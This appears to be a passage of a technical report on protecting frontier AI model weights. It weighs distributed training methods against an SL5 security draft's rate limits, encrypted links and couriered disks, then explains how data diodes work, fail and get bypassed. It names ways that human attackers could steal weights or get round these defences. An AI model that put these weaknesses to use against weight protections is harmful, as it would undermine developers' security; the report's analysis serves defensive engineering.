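Splitting up the work can also reduce the time lost when hardware fails. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google simulated a training run on 1.2 million chips, assuming that each chip failed about once a year. The cluster spent 58% of its time on useful work when the chips trained as one group, and 88% when they were split into eight groups that could each keep training without the others.

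### Gradients at every step

In each training step, the computers process a batch of data and calculate a gradient, which contains one number per parameter showing how to change that parameter to improve the model. If sites A and B each hold a full copy of the model, each can process half the batch, but they have to average their gradients before updating the parameters. *Agora* (2026) describes ordinary training as a series of barriers, where every copy waits for the exchange and then applies the same update, which keeps the copies identical.

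A large model doesn't fit on one processor, so each copy is spread over many processors, which exchange data throughout the step. *Agora* says this exchange requires delays under ten microseconds and bandwidth of hundreds of gigabits a second between devices. The round trip between A and B takes 8 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times too long. Engineers therefore keep each copy in one building and exchange only gradients between buildings, as in the design described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026).

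In the worked example, a gradient with two bytes for each of the 2 trillion parameters comes to 4 TB, which takes 80 seconds to send over the 400 Gbit/s link. If the computing in each step takes 10 seconds, the processors would work for 10 seconds out of every 90. Encryption adds little to the delay, about one second for two layers of IPsec with 9,000-byte packets. To keep the processors busy 95% of the time, the sites would have to finish the exchange in about half a second, which requires 61 Tbit/s, or 152 such links.

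### Updates after many local steps

DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication) is a Google DeepMind method that lets each site train alone for a while. Both sites start from the same weights θ and take H steps on their own data. Site A ends with weights θ_A and site B with θ_B. They then exchange and average the distances they have moved:

Δ = ½(θ − θ_A) + ½(θ − θ_B)

A second optimiser treats Δ as one large gradient and uses it to update θ. Simply subtracting Δ would give the average of the two sites' weights. Douillard, Rush and colleagues note that the original DiLoCo work got a much better model by adding momentum, which moves each update partly in the direction of earlier ones.

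The update is as large as a gradient, but the sites exchange it only once every H steps. If H is 500, the 80-second transfer averages 0.16 seconds per step, and the processors are busy 98% of the time.

Later versions also spread out the traffic. Google's 2026 system divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronises one at each step, while training continues. In the example, a fragment would be 167 GB and take 3.3 seconds to send, well within a 10-second step. A central program, the syncer, combines the fragments and does not wait for every site. If an encryptor failed closed and cut off site B, both sites could keep training, and B would catch up later. Outages of an encrypted link therefore disrupt training much less than they would if the sites had to complete an exchange at every step.

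The syncer needs protection too. It runs on ordinary processors and does little computing, but it holds a complete copy of the weights. It also sends updated weights back to the sites, so the whole model crosses the network every 24 steps.

Compression reduces the traffic further. The Google team shortened each number in the update from 16 bits to 4, which raised the model's error on test data by only 0.09%. The error rose by 32% with 2 bits and by 83% with 1 bit. At 4 bits, the example's update shrinks to 1 TB and takes 20 seconds to send.

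The team also calculated the bandwidth a 5-billion-parameter model would need across eight data centres, with one-second steps and processors busy 95% of the time.

| Method | Gbit/s needed |
|---|---|
| Gradients at every step | 198 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits per number | 3.3 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits per number | 0.84 |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the system, compares the first figure with the last. About 60-fold of that saving comes from the training method and the other fourfold from compression. Developers can also compress ordinary gradients to some extent.

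Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using 2 to 5 Gbit/s of bandwidth between them. According to the announcement, this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same distances. The team's paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large conventional run would reserve far more bandwidth. The stronger evidence is that the distributed run was about as fast as a run using the same method inside one data centre.

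### How well the models turn out

In Google's tests, models of up to 9 billion parameters trained with Decoupled DiLoCo did about as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained models. The example's model is over 200 times larger than the largest of these. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which such methods improved with model size and sometimes beat conventional training, and *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a version for models above 100 billion parameters. The trend is encouraging, but a developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run would want evidence from models much closer in size to its own.

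Longer gaps between exchanges seem to reduce model quality somewhat. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured this on a small language model using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With two machines, perplexity was 34.1 with an exchange at every step, 35.4 with one every 128 steps and 36.4 with one every 512. With four machines, the figures were 34.1, 33.3 and 36.0. The differences at 128 steps could be noise, but perplexity was worse at 512 steps in both cases.

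### Samples and fresh weights

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, called samples, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. One site can generate the samples while another trains the model. The first site sends samples to the second, which sends back updated weights so that the next samples come from the improved model.

*TensorHub* (2026) tested this with a 9-billion-parameter model, using 16 processors for training in one data centre and 8 for sampling in another. Each sampling processor spent 7.8 seconds of a 68-second step waiting for new weights. The system cut the step to 60 seconds by sending the weights between data centres once and having the other sampling machines copy them locally.

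A site that only generates samples needs to send out very little data, while the training site has to send out the entire model repeatedly. If the example's model generated 10,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, the samples would total 400 MB and cross the link in 8 milliseconds. The updated weights total 2 TB and take 40 seconds.

### The links that developers use

Training across sites is no longer unusual. According to *Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, Google has said it trained Gemini in several data centres, and OpenAI has confirmed it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. On a much smaller scale, a group trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 across three continents.

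Microsoft's two sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the dedicated optical network that joins them, and an executive put its capacity at up to 400 Tbit/s. Meta's Prometheus cluster fills several buildings in Ohio. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reports that the first stage is complete and that Meta used it in training its Muse Wonder models. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 Pbit/s (a petabit is a thousand terabits) between a pair of regions. Meta plans to extend its AI clusters over hundreds of kilometres, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. WhiteFiber, a smaller data-centre company, runs a fast link over 83 km of leased fibre, according to WEKA's promotional *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026).

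| | Distance | Bandwidth | Time to send 4 TB | Encryption mentioned for this link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, between regions | Not given | 16–48 Pbit/s | 0.7–2 milliseconds | MACsec |
| Microsoft, Wisconsin to Atlanta | 1,100 km | Up to 400 Tbit/s for the whole network | 0.08 seconds | None |
| WhiteFiber | 83 km | 136 Tbit/s | 0.24 seconds | None |
| Google's 12-billion-parameter test | Four US regions | 2–5 Gbit/s | 1.8–4.4 hours | None |

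The times leave out the delay of light in the fibre, which on the longer routes is greater than Meta's whole transfer time.

Of the four companies, only Meta says how it encrypts its link. Microsoft probably encrypts its link too. Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements* says the company uses MACsec whenever traffic for Azure, its cloud service, leaves its physical control between data centres, and its *Double encryption* says TLS also protects that traffic. Neither page mentions the AI network. No company in the table mentions using two inline encryptors from different suppliers.

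Linking two of Meta's regions at 16 Pbit/s would take 40,000 encryptors of 400 Gbit/s at each end for one layer of encryption, and 80,000 for two. Nested encryption is far easier when the sites exchange updates infrequently, which takes only four encryptors in the example.

Encryption also limits what the network can do. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* proposes saving bandwidth by having programmable chips in the network add up the sites' updates on the way. The chips can't add updates protected by ordinary encryption, so they would have to sit on the red side, where the updates are decrypted, in a building as well protected as the training computers.

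### What the SL5 draft allows

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets the developer's network span distant sites over encrypted links, but it confines each weight enclave to a single facility and requires training to take place inside an enclave. It also bans direct network connections between enclaves, even encrypted ones. An enclave's outbound rate limit is a hardware cap on how fast data can leave, and staff must send any transfer that exceeds it on encrypted physical media such as disks.

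The draft also requires protected cabling, which runs through strong conduit with tamper alarms, for all enclave traffic that leaves the hardened area around the enclave. This includes encrypted traffic, whereas US rules for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence require such cabling only for unencrypted traffic. A developer can install it between neighbouring buildings, but connecting sites A and B would take 800 km of it, and the developer would have to send guards whenever an alarm went off.

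How large a training cluster the rules allow depends on what counts as a single facility. The cabling rule mentions encrypted connections between buildings, which suggests that an enclave could cover a campus. In that case, a developer could build a very large cluster, as long as it could get enough power in one place. If a facility means one building, the limit is much tighter, because a cluster of more than 100,000 processors inevitably spans several buildings, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*.

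Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites may be infeasible under these rules or may need a very different approach. They give the speculative example of reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

### Why a rate limit and training conflict

The example's link can carry a full copy of the weights in 40 seconds. Lowering its speed doesn't help much, because an update is about as large as the model. Let W be the size of the weights, U the size of an update, and T the shortest time in which the developer is willing to let a thief copy the model. The rate limit must then be no higher than W/T, and sending one update takes

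U ÷ (W/T) = T × U/W

This formula depends on the model's size only relative to the update's, and it does not depend on the cable's speed. If the developer wants a theft to take at least 100 days, the limit in the example is 1.85 Mbit/s.

| What the site sends | Size | Time at 1.85 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Update with 16 bits per number | 4 TB | 200 days |
| Update with 4 bits per number | 1 TB | 50 days |
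| Update compressed to a fourteenth | 0.29 TB | 14 days |
| Update to 1% of the parameters, at 16 bits | 40 GB | 2 days |
| 10,000 samples | 0.4 GB | 29 minutes |

The third row uses the largest saving reported in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, which came from a test on two machines. With four machines, the saving was only about eightfold.

The fourth row assumes that the developer trains only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Developers often adjust a finished model this way, but they don't normally train a large one from scratch like this. The first copy of the model would still have to reach the other site on a disk.

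Thiergart and colleagues base their rate limit on the assumption that protected models are much larger than anything that needs to leave the enclave, and they call for other controls where that isn't true. Samples are easily small enough to meet this assumption, but ordinary training updates are not.

A developer might instead allow a fast link and watch for unusual transfers, but a thief's copy of the model could look just like a routine recovery. When a group of processors rejoins a run in Google's system, another group sends it the current weights and the optimiser's records, which together are three times the size of the model. At two bytes per number, that would be 12 TB in the example and would take four minutes at the link's full speed.

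### The case for trusting paired encryptors

A fast link between two enclaves, A and B, doesn't lead to the outside world. If both enclaves meet the same standard, weights sent from A to B are as safe at B as they were at A. Only the cable between them is exposed, and the encryptors protect the data on it. An intruder on A's computers could send the model over the link, but an accomplice tapping the cable would receive only encrypted data. To get anything readable out, they would have to defeat the encryptors or use a slow covert channel such as packet timing.

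The draft already relies on paired encryptors to protect the developer's secrets other than model weights. It allows source code and research notes to cross between sites, and a valuable algorithm is so short that no practical rate limit would protect it. If the encryptors failed, the developer would lose those secrets at once, whatever the rule for weights. Anyone who accepts this risk for algorithms but not for weights needs a reason to treat them differently.

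If a developer can't get enough power at one site, a ban on fast links may lead it to train the model outside the secure network altogether. The weights would then have less protection than a good pair of encryptors could have given them.

The main weakness of a fast link is that it removes the protection of a rate limit, which would slow a thief down even if every other defence had failed, including defences that the developer wrongly believes are working. If the encryptors fail, an eavesdropper who can decrypt the link doesn't need to break into a site, because the training traffic contains the model. With Google's method, 24 steps of recorded traffic would be enough, but the original DiLoCo exchanges only changes to the weights, so the eavesdropper would also need the starting weights.

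Encryptors also do not protect against a bad update from a genuine site. Each site's updates change the other's weights, so a saboteur at A could damage the model at B without entering B. Updates carried on disks pose the same risk, although a slower schedule gives staff more time to test each one before using it.

### The case for physical media

Couriers can move data quickly on disks. If couriers leave sites A and B at the same time, each with a 4 TB update for the other site, and arrive ten hours later, the average rate is about 0.9 Gbit/s in each direction. Larger disks would raise the rate but would not shorten the delay, which is the weakness of using couriers.

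With 10-second steps, each site would take 3,600 steps before it received the other's update. That is seven times the longest gap in the small-model experiment, and quality had already slipped at that gap. If the sites waited for the couriers after every 500 steps, the processors would be idle 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning suits this schedule better because its steps tend to be longer. At *TensorHub*'s original 68 seconds per step, ten hours is about 530 steps, close to the gaps that researchers have tried. A daily exchange would mean about 1,270 steps. These figures give some support to the example in the SL5 draft, but the DiLoCo experiments described here concern training on text and images, so someone would still have to show that reinforcement learning works with such long gaps.

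Shipping disks between sites improves security because it requires no permanent high-speed path out of the enclave. A remote hacker can't copy a disk in a locked case, and if a thief takes the disk, its absence is evidence of the theft. The sending site can also withhold the decryption key until the disk arrives with its seals intact. It can then send the key over the slow network, since 32 bytes fit easily under the network's rate limit. If a preshared key protects that message, an attacker who copied the disk could not decrypt it even with a quantum computer.

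But a disk that can hold a 4 TB update can also hold two copies of the model. Physical media therefore bypass the rate limit as completely as a fast cable would, so security depends on the people who load, seal and carry the disks. Thiergart and colleagues expect operations on weights to need the approval of two people, at least one of them with the highest internal clearance, but two bribed employees could defeat that rule. Each disk could also bring malware into the receiving site, and staff may stop checking disks carefully when they arrive every day.

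Which option is safer depends on whether the developer has more reason to doubt its encryptors or its staff. For training from scratch, the option with long gaps may be impractical regardless of its security, which leaves a fast encrypted link or a single campus. A developer that can find enough power for one campus doesn't need to link sites.

Thiergart and colleagues list their doubts about long-distance links among the three main open questions in their draft, and ask for ways to train with physical media if such links can't be secured. They have not yet set a figure for the outbound rate limit. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes starting with small government pilot facilities that run finished models and do no large-scale training. This would let engineers test most of the other defences first.

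## How a data diode works

Telemetry needs only a one-way link, which a data diode provides because it has no hardware for sending data back. The device is simple, but most network software relies on replies, so most of the engineering goes into working without them.

### A link with one fibre missing

An ordinary fibre-optic link has two fibres, one for each direction. A transceiver at each end has a light source that feeds one fibre and a detector that reads the other. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), a report for Australia's defence department, describes a diode built from standard transceivers with one of the fibres left out. Stevens described the missing fibre as the essential part of the device. Malware on the receiving computer can switch that computer's light source on and off, but no fibre carries the light to the sender.

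The guarantee holds only if nobody has connected a second fibre or replaced the receiver's detector with a part that can also emit light. Staff can check for a second fibre by looking at the cables. Stevens ruled out transceivers that send and receive over a single fibre because light could travel back along that fibre.

Other early diodes used the same principle. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes one that Curt Nilsen made from a light-emitting diode and a photodetector. He worked on arms-control monitoring and wanted to send the same unclassified data to people on classified and unclassified computers.

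Commercial products put the optical parts in a sealed unit. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) sets out the manufacturer's claims for a Dutch model. A photocell turns the incoming light into an electrical signal, which drives a light source on the other side of an aluminium case. The output cannot turn light back into a signal. The unit contains no software, memory or settings, so an attacker has nothing to reprogram.

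A diode can also be cheap. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) assembled one for about $70 from an optical splitter and two media converters, which are small boxes that join copper network cable to fibre. They covered the receiving converter's light source with electrical tape.

### Which part is physically one-way

In a unidirectional gateway, the software that deals with ordinary programs runs on separate servers. BAE Systems' diode is a one-way optical repeater, and the company supplies "Data Pump" applications for the servers on either side of it. Arbit (2021), a Danish manufacturer, calls its sending and receiving servers the Pitcher and the Catcher.

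In both products, only the optical part is physically one-way. The servers are ordinary computers with flaws that need fixing and settings that an administrator can get wrong. An attacker who took over both servers could delete, alter or invent telemetry.

| Device | What enforces the direction | Checks content | Can return a confirmation from the far side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Software rules | Usually only headers | Yes |
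| Guard | Usually software rules | Yes | If its rules allow it |
| Data diode | Missing hardware | No | No |
| Unidirectional gateway | The diode inside it | If its software does | No |

An operator can combine these devices, for example by placing a guard in front of a diode to check each message before it leaves.

Some products with "diode" in their name are not physically one-way. Airbus (2025) advertises a "software data diode" that uses web server status codes to tell the sender whether each transfer succeeded. This makes faults easier to find, but the codes travel back to the sender, so software has to ensure that no other data comes with them. A buyer who wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on software needs a different product.

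The US Naval Research Laboratory's data pump is a compromise between the two designs. It carries data in one direction and lets short acknowledgements return. Someone who controlled both ends could send data back by varying the delay before each acknowledgement. Stevens treats a diode as the limiting case of a pump, where the return channel has no capacity.

In *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid*, a study of control systems for power networks, Chan and Zhou (2022) doubt that a diode with an added return channel keeps its advantage over a firewall. They prefer to treat such a link as two-way and install defences that detect false commands.

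### One log message from end to end

Suppose a cooling pump at site A stops and its controller writes a 200-byte log message for the outside monitoring centre. The logging program uses TCP (Transmission Control Protocol), which most network programs use to deliver data completely and in order. It opens a connection to the sending proxy, a server inside the facility that stands in for the distant log server. The proxy answers the connection request and acknowledges the message, as Chan and Zhou describe.

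The sending proxy then removes everything that belongs to the TCP connection and puts the remaining message in a UDP (User Datagram Protocol) packet, which is simpler and needs no reply. It also adds a sequence number and a checksum, a short value calculated from the contents. In Stevens's prototype, the sender first transmitted a small packet with the type, length, origin, destination and serial number of the data, then the data itself, then another small packet to mark the end.

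The proxy's network card turns the packet into pulses of light. At the example's 10 Mbit/s, the 200 bytes take 0.16 milliseconds to send. On the other side of the diode, the receiving proxy checks the packet and extracts the message. It then opens its own TCP connection to the real log server and delivers the message. The log server's acknowledgements stop at the receiving proxy.

The logging program has received an acknowledgement too, but only from a machine in its own building, which would have sent the same one even if someone had unplugged the fibre.

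Some programs need changes to work across a one-way link. *Welcome to Lidi's documentation!* introduces lidi, an open-source program from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, that copies TCP connections across such a link. According to the documentation of a modified version, the receiver opens and closes its connections to match those on the sending side, and each application must open a connection, send its data and close the connection again. A program that keeps one connection open all day and uses it occasionally would need changes, because the receiver closes unused connections after a while.

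The logging program's TLS encryption also has to end at the sending proxy. A TLS connection begins with a two-way negotiation, so the program can set one up only with that proxy, which then holds the message in readable form. Chan and Zhou mention that the proxies may encrypt the data again for the crossing. The proxies can't negotiate keys over a diode, so staff would have to load the keys in advance.

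### Replacing TCP, address lookup and link negotiation

TCP opens a connection with a request, a reply and a confirmation. The request can cross a diode, but the reply cannot return, so the sender never sends any data. TCP would fail even if the connection were already open, because a sender transmits only a limited amount of data before it has to wait for an acknowledgement. The proxies avoid both problems by using UDP between them.

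Address lookup fails for a similar reason. To send a packet over Ethernet, a computer needs the hardware address of the receiving network adapter. If it knows only the IP address, it broadcasts a request to the local network and waits for the owner of that address to reply. An administrator can avoid this lookup by entering the receiver's hardware address by hand, but if someone later replaces the receiver's network adapter, the sender will keep using the old address and report no error. Alternatively, the software can send to a broadcast address, which every adapter on the link accepts.

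The network equipment itself is also designed to receive a response. Two Ethernet devices normally negotiate settings before they exchange data, and many fibre transceivers do not work if they detect no incoming light. Stevens solved this by adding a third transceiver solely to shine light at the sender's detector. Story and den Besten used their splitter to send part of the sender's light back to the sender. The diode that van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh describe has a port on the sending side that maintains an ordinary two-way link with the sender. None of these methods carries data from the receiver.

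*data diode*, a page of build notes on GitHub, warns about a related feature called Far End Fault. A media converter with this feature stops transmitting when it no longer receives light, so that both ends detect a broken fibre. On a diode, the feature can shut down a link that is working as intended. Some converters have a switch to turn it off.

### Why packets go missing

A diode joins two computers directly, with no busy routers in between to drop packets. When packets are lost, the cause is usually the receiving computer. Its operating system stores incoming packets in a buffer until the receiving program collects them. If the program pauses, for example to write to a disk, the buffer fills up and the operating system discards the packets that arrive next.

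The buffer can fill quickly. Linux gives a UDP program 213 kB by default, which holds 1.7 milliseconds of data at 1 Gbit/s, or 170 milliseconds at the example's telemetry rate of 10 Mbit/s.

With TCP, the receiver requests missing packets again. A diode blocks that request, so the sender has to allow for losses in advance. It can send more slowly, send everything more than once, or add forward error correction.

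Sending packets more slowly gives the receiving program more time to empty the buffer and adds no data to the transfer. Stevens's software let the operator set a delay between packets, although he preferred a faster receiving computer. He also cited a 1998 experiment in which larger buffers and a higher priority for the receiving program allowed lossless transfers at 98% of a 10 Mbit/s link's capacity.

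Repetition halves the useful capacity if the sender transmits everything twice, but it needs very little software.

Forward error correction adds repair packets that the receiver can use to reconstruct lost ones. The simplest kind uses XOR, the operation that encryptors use to combine a keystream with a packet. Suppose that three tiny packets contain 1011, 0110 and 1100. The sender combines them into one repair packet:

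1011 ⊕ 0110 ⊕ 1100 = 0001

If the second packet is lost, the receiver combines the other two with the repair packet:

1011 ⊕ 1100 ⊕ 0001 = 0110

This can restore any one of the three packets, but it fails if two are lost. Codes that survive more losses work like drawing a line through points. Two points determine a straight line, so if the sender transmits five points on the line, the receiver can lose any three and still draw it. With curves instead of lines, the sender can add 20 repair packets to 100 data packets, and the receiver can recover the data after losing any 20 of the 120.

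The methods can be compared on a file of 100 packets in two cases. In the first, each packet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost, independently of the others. In the second, the receiver pauses and misses ten data packets in a row.

| Method | Packets sent | Chance of an incomplete file with independent losses | After ten losses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100 | 9.5% | Incomplete |
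| Whole file sent twice | 200 | 0.01% | Complete |
| 4 repair packets | 104 | 1 in 12 million | Incomplete |
| 20 repair packets | 120 | Negligible | Complete |

When packets are lost independently, four repair packets protect the file far better than a second copy and add far less traffic. They cannot recover ten packets lost in a row, but a second copy can, because the sender transmits it after the whole of the first.

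Error correction can also delay messages, because the software works on blocks of data. According to ANSSI's *Oneshot Lidi*, lidi's standard block is 734,928 bytes, with 2% repair data. At 10 Mbit/s, a block takes 0.59 seconds to fill. For an alarm, the operator can set lidi to send data immediately.

### How the receiver notices a gap

The sending proxy receives no signal showing whether a message arrived. Only the receiving side can detect a loss, and it needs some help from the sender.

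The receiver detects lost packets mainly by checking sequence numbers. If packets 41 and 43 arrive without 42, then 42 is missing. But if 43 is the last packet of the night and it is lost, the receiver can't detect the loss until the next packet arrives in the morning. It also can't distinguish a broken cable from a period when the facility is sending nothing.

A heartbeat, a small message sent at regular intervals, solves the second problem. Lidi's *Timers*, a page from the modified version's documentation, gives the interval as one second. The receiver logs a warning if it gets no heartbeat for two seconds. By then the example's telemetry line could have lost 2.5 MB. If each heartbeat also included the latest sequence number, the receiver could detect a lost final message. Stevens similarly suggested sending a regular summary of everything transmitted, which software on the receiving side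 could compare with its own records.

Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, ends each transfer with a digest of all the data, which the receiver compares with a digest of what arrived. This detects accidental errors but not deliberate falsification, because someone who controlled the sending proxy could calculate a correct digest for false data. If falsified telemetry is a concern, the computers that produce the logs can sign them before they reach the proxy.

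The receiver also needs a time limit for missing data. In the modified version of lidi, the receiver waits one second for the missing parts of a block and then tries to decode what it has. If decoding fails, the whole session is lost, including blocks that arrived intact. A continuous stream of logs is therefore safer sent in many short sessions than in one long one.

Recovering lost data requires a person. Stevens's receiving software listed the serial numbers of missing files, and the sending software kept copies to retransmit. Someone had to pass the list to the sending side, and Stevens specified that they not do this electronically, since that would create a return channel. The example's telemetry comes to 108 GB a day, so an ordinary disk inside the facility could hold a week of it in case staff at the monitoring centre phoned to ask for a repeat.

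### Testing a $70 diode

Story and den Besten, of Clark University and the Dutch Ministry of Defence, measured how often transfers through a diode fail and why. They connected two small Intel PCs running Linux through their $70 diode, and later repeated some tests with two Mac minis. Each transfer carried 1 Gbit (125 MB) of random data. They made 10,000 transfers with each combination of settings and compared the data sent with the data received.

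A minimal test program recorded exactly which packets disappeared. On Linux, 99.99% of the losses occurred because the receiving program read too slowly and its buffer overflowed. Of 18,484 failed transfers, only eight had another cause. Other losses came to about one packet in 50 million, so the cheap optical hardware was not the main cause of loss.

Packets were lost in clusters. In 25 failed transfers that the researchers examined, one to six packets were missing, all within a few places of each other. On the Macs, they found runs of 13 to 80 consecutive lost packets. A code that protects each packet with its immediate neighbours does little against such losses, so the researchers advise sending redundant data some distance from the data it protects.

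The design of the receiving program greatly affected how many transfers succeeded. When a single thread (one sequence of instructions) both collected packets and wrote them out, only 32.62% of transfers succeeded at 500 Mbit/s. When a second thread did the writing, all 10,000 succeeded. A larger buffer could make as much difference. On the Macs, with small packets at 1 Gbit/s, every transfer failed with a 213 kB buffer and every one succeeded with an 8.4 MB buffer.

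Sending more slowly did not always help. The single-threaded program that reached 32.62% at 500 Mbit/s reached 75.29% at 750 Mbit/s and 99.61% with no limit. Some settings on the Macs showed the same pattern. Stevens's advice to slow down an unreliable link is therefore unsafe as a general rule, though it worked on Linux for programs with a separate thread for writing. An operator should test the actual receiver at several speeds, including low ones. pydiode avoids this problem by filling gaps with padding and repeats, so that it always sends at the chosen rate.

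The researchers then compared four programs on Linux. They used only settings available to an ordinary user, except for the address that UDPcast and lidi require to be entered by hand.

| Program | Setting | Successful transfers | Average time for 1 Gbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | No protection available | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast | No error correction, no speed limit | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast | 32 repair packets per 128 data packets, 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s |
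| lidi | 2% repair data (the default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi | 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | Everything sent once, no speed limit | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode | Everything sent twice, no speed limit | 100% | 2.35 s |

netcat is a basic tool for sending data over a network, and about one second of its time was a fixed wait at the end. UDPcast was designed to send the same data to many computers at once.

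lidi's results show why clusters matter. It divides a standard block into about 500 packets, so 2% of repair data gives it roughly ten spare packets. Among the transfers that failed at this setting, the median number of lost packets was 57. At 50% it has about 250 spare packets for each block, and all 93 transfers that lost packets still succeeded.

Forward error correction was neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable transfer. pydiode sends everything twice, which is wasteful in theory, yet it was faster than UDPcast's reliable setting. One reason is that, on Linux, pydiode put up to 65,507 bytes in each packet and UDPcast only 1,472, so UDPcast's receiver had far more packets to handle. pydiode repeats data in groups of 100 packets, which protects it against the loss of up to 100 in a row. This covers the clusters of up to 80 that the researchers found on the Macs, but one of the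 unexplained Linux failures involved as many as 109 missing packets, so this protection may not always be enough.

The speed differences hardly matter for telemetry, because even the slowest reliable setting carried about 250 Mbit/s, 25 times what the example needs. The amount of code may be a better reason to choose one program over another. pydiode has 1,887 lines, while lidi has 3,592 of its own and uses outside libraries with another 887,355. A developer that has to inspect everything it installs inside a secure facility would find pydiode much easier to review.

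### What two computers on a bench cannot show

Ten thousand successes in a row for a setting are still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.03%. The example's telemetry line sends 1 Gbit every 100 seconds, or 864 times a day, so at that rate it would lose data about once every four days. Story and den Besten wrote one of the programs they compared, but they published their settings and main code, so the results are easy to check.

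The test computers also ran no other tasks. A real receiving proxy may handle hundreds of connections, scan files for malware and install updates, any of which can make it pause. Log messages are short and irregular, unlike the steady gigabit of random data used in the test. The researchers tested only two kinds of computer and did not test Windows.

Long-term reliability may depend on faults outside the diode. The Mac minis repeatedly crashed during long runs, in three cases after 35, 48 and 71 hours. When a lidi transfer failed, the receiving program waited indefinitely, and one UDPcast receiver was still waiting hours later. An unattended proxy therefore needs a separate program that detects stalls and restarts it.

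The tests measured how well data gets through in the permitted direction. Nobody tried to send data back, so the tests add no evidence about security beyond what the hardware's construction already provides.

### Cost and speed

Story and den Besten cite commercial prices above $100,000, more than a thousand times the $70 cost of their parts. The comparison is not quite fair, because a commercial gateway may include two servers, software for many types of traffic, independent evaluation and technical support. The $70 also excludes the two computers and the time needed to set them up. The optics account for little of the price difference. Story and den Besten note that manufacturers publish no reliability figures, so a buyer can't tell whether a $100,000 product loses less data than properly configured free software.

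Most commercial diodes run at speeds from 100 Mbit/s to 10 Gbit/s. BAE Systems sells 100 Mbit/s, 1 Gbit/s and 10 Gbit/s versions, and OPSWAT offers the same three speeds as upgrades of one product. The slowest would have ten times the capacity needed for the example's telemetry, and a facility that wants to limit how much data can leave has no reason to buy a faster one.

### What a high rating covers

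Several diodes have the top rating under Common Criteria, the international evaluation system that also covers encryptors. The system has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, and the highest, EAL7, requires a formal mathematical model of the security policy as well as extensive testing. The level measures how thoroughly the evaluators checked the manufacturer's claims, not how much the manufacturer claimed. A diode can reach EAL7 because its manufacturer only has to demonstrate one simple property, that nothing passes from output to input.

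The certified part may be a small piece of the product. In *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite*, Peters and Borch (2020) describe a plug-in module with a light detector and no light source. The EAL7+ rating (the "+" marks an extra requirement on fixing flaws) covers that module, but not the servers on both sides or the software that transfers the data. Peters and Borch also state that the security policy does not guarantee delivery, so a certified diode could lose every packet and still meet its claims.

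*Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* (Ton, 2023) describes the tests on the Dutch diode. The evaluators spent ten days trying to disturb the device, and also measured how much of a signal from the receiving side reached its power connections. Ten days would be very little for an encryptor, which has keys and key-agreement software, but it is more reassuring for a device with no software.

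TrustCB's *Certificate* (2023) is valid until September 2028. TrustCB, the Dutch certification body, reissued it in December 2025 under the manufacturer's new name, Sentyron. Countries in the worldwide Common Criteria agreement have to recognise this evaluation only up to EAL2, and those in the European agreement only up to EAL4. A US buyer may find the Dutch evidence convincing, but US authorities need not treat the device as EAL7.

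### How installation can defeat the guarantee

Ton warns that the device is "critically dependent on the operational environment". The manufacturers' claims rest on conditions that only the customer can meet.

| Condition | What can happen if the customer breaks it |
|---|---|
| Diodes are the only connection between the two networks | Data returns over another cable |
| All of them point the same way | A second diode carries the replies |
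| Nobody on the receiving network controls the diode's power | They can signal to the sender by switching it on and off |
| The site protects the diode as strictly as the more sensitive network requires | An intruder replaces or bypasses it |
| The installer is competent and follows the instructions | Signals leak past the diode |

The first four conditions come from the Dutch diode's documents, and the last from Arbit's. The power condition exists because the Dutch diode shines light back at the sender to keep its link working. If someone on the receiving side could switch the diode off and on, the sender would detect the light going out and returning. This would create a return channel, which the diode is supposed to prevent, though at one bit a second it would carry only about 11 kB a day.

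Accidentally bypassing the diode with a second cable is a much more likely mistake. Arbit's servers each have a separate port for remote management. An administrator who connected both management ports to the same office network, to manage the servers from one desk, would create a two-way path around the diode. The diode would keep working and give no sign of the problem. Story and den Besten connected their test computers with an extra Ethernet cable to automate the transfers. That was harmless in the laboratory, but someone could easily leave such a cable in place when a trial system goes into service.

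Customers sometimes add the return path on purpose. OPSWAT advertises a "Back-to-Back Mode" that uses two diodes to support two-way work, which breaks the condition that all diodes point the same way. Each fibre carries data in only one direction, but the pair forms an ordinary two-way connection whose security depends on the software at the ends.

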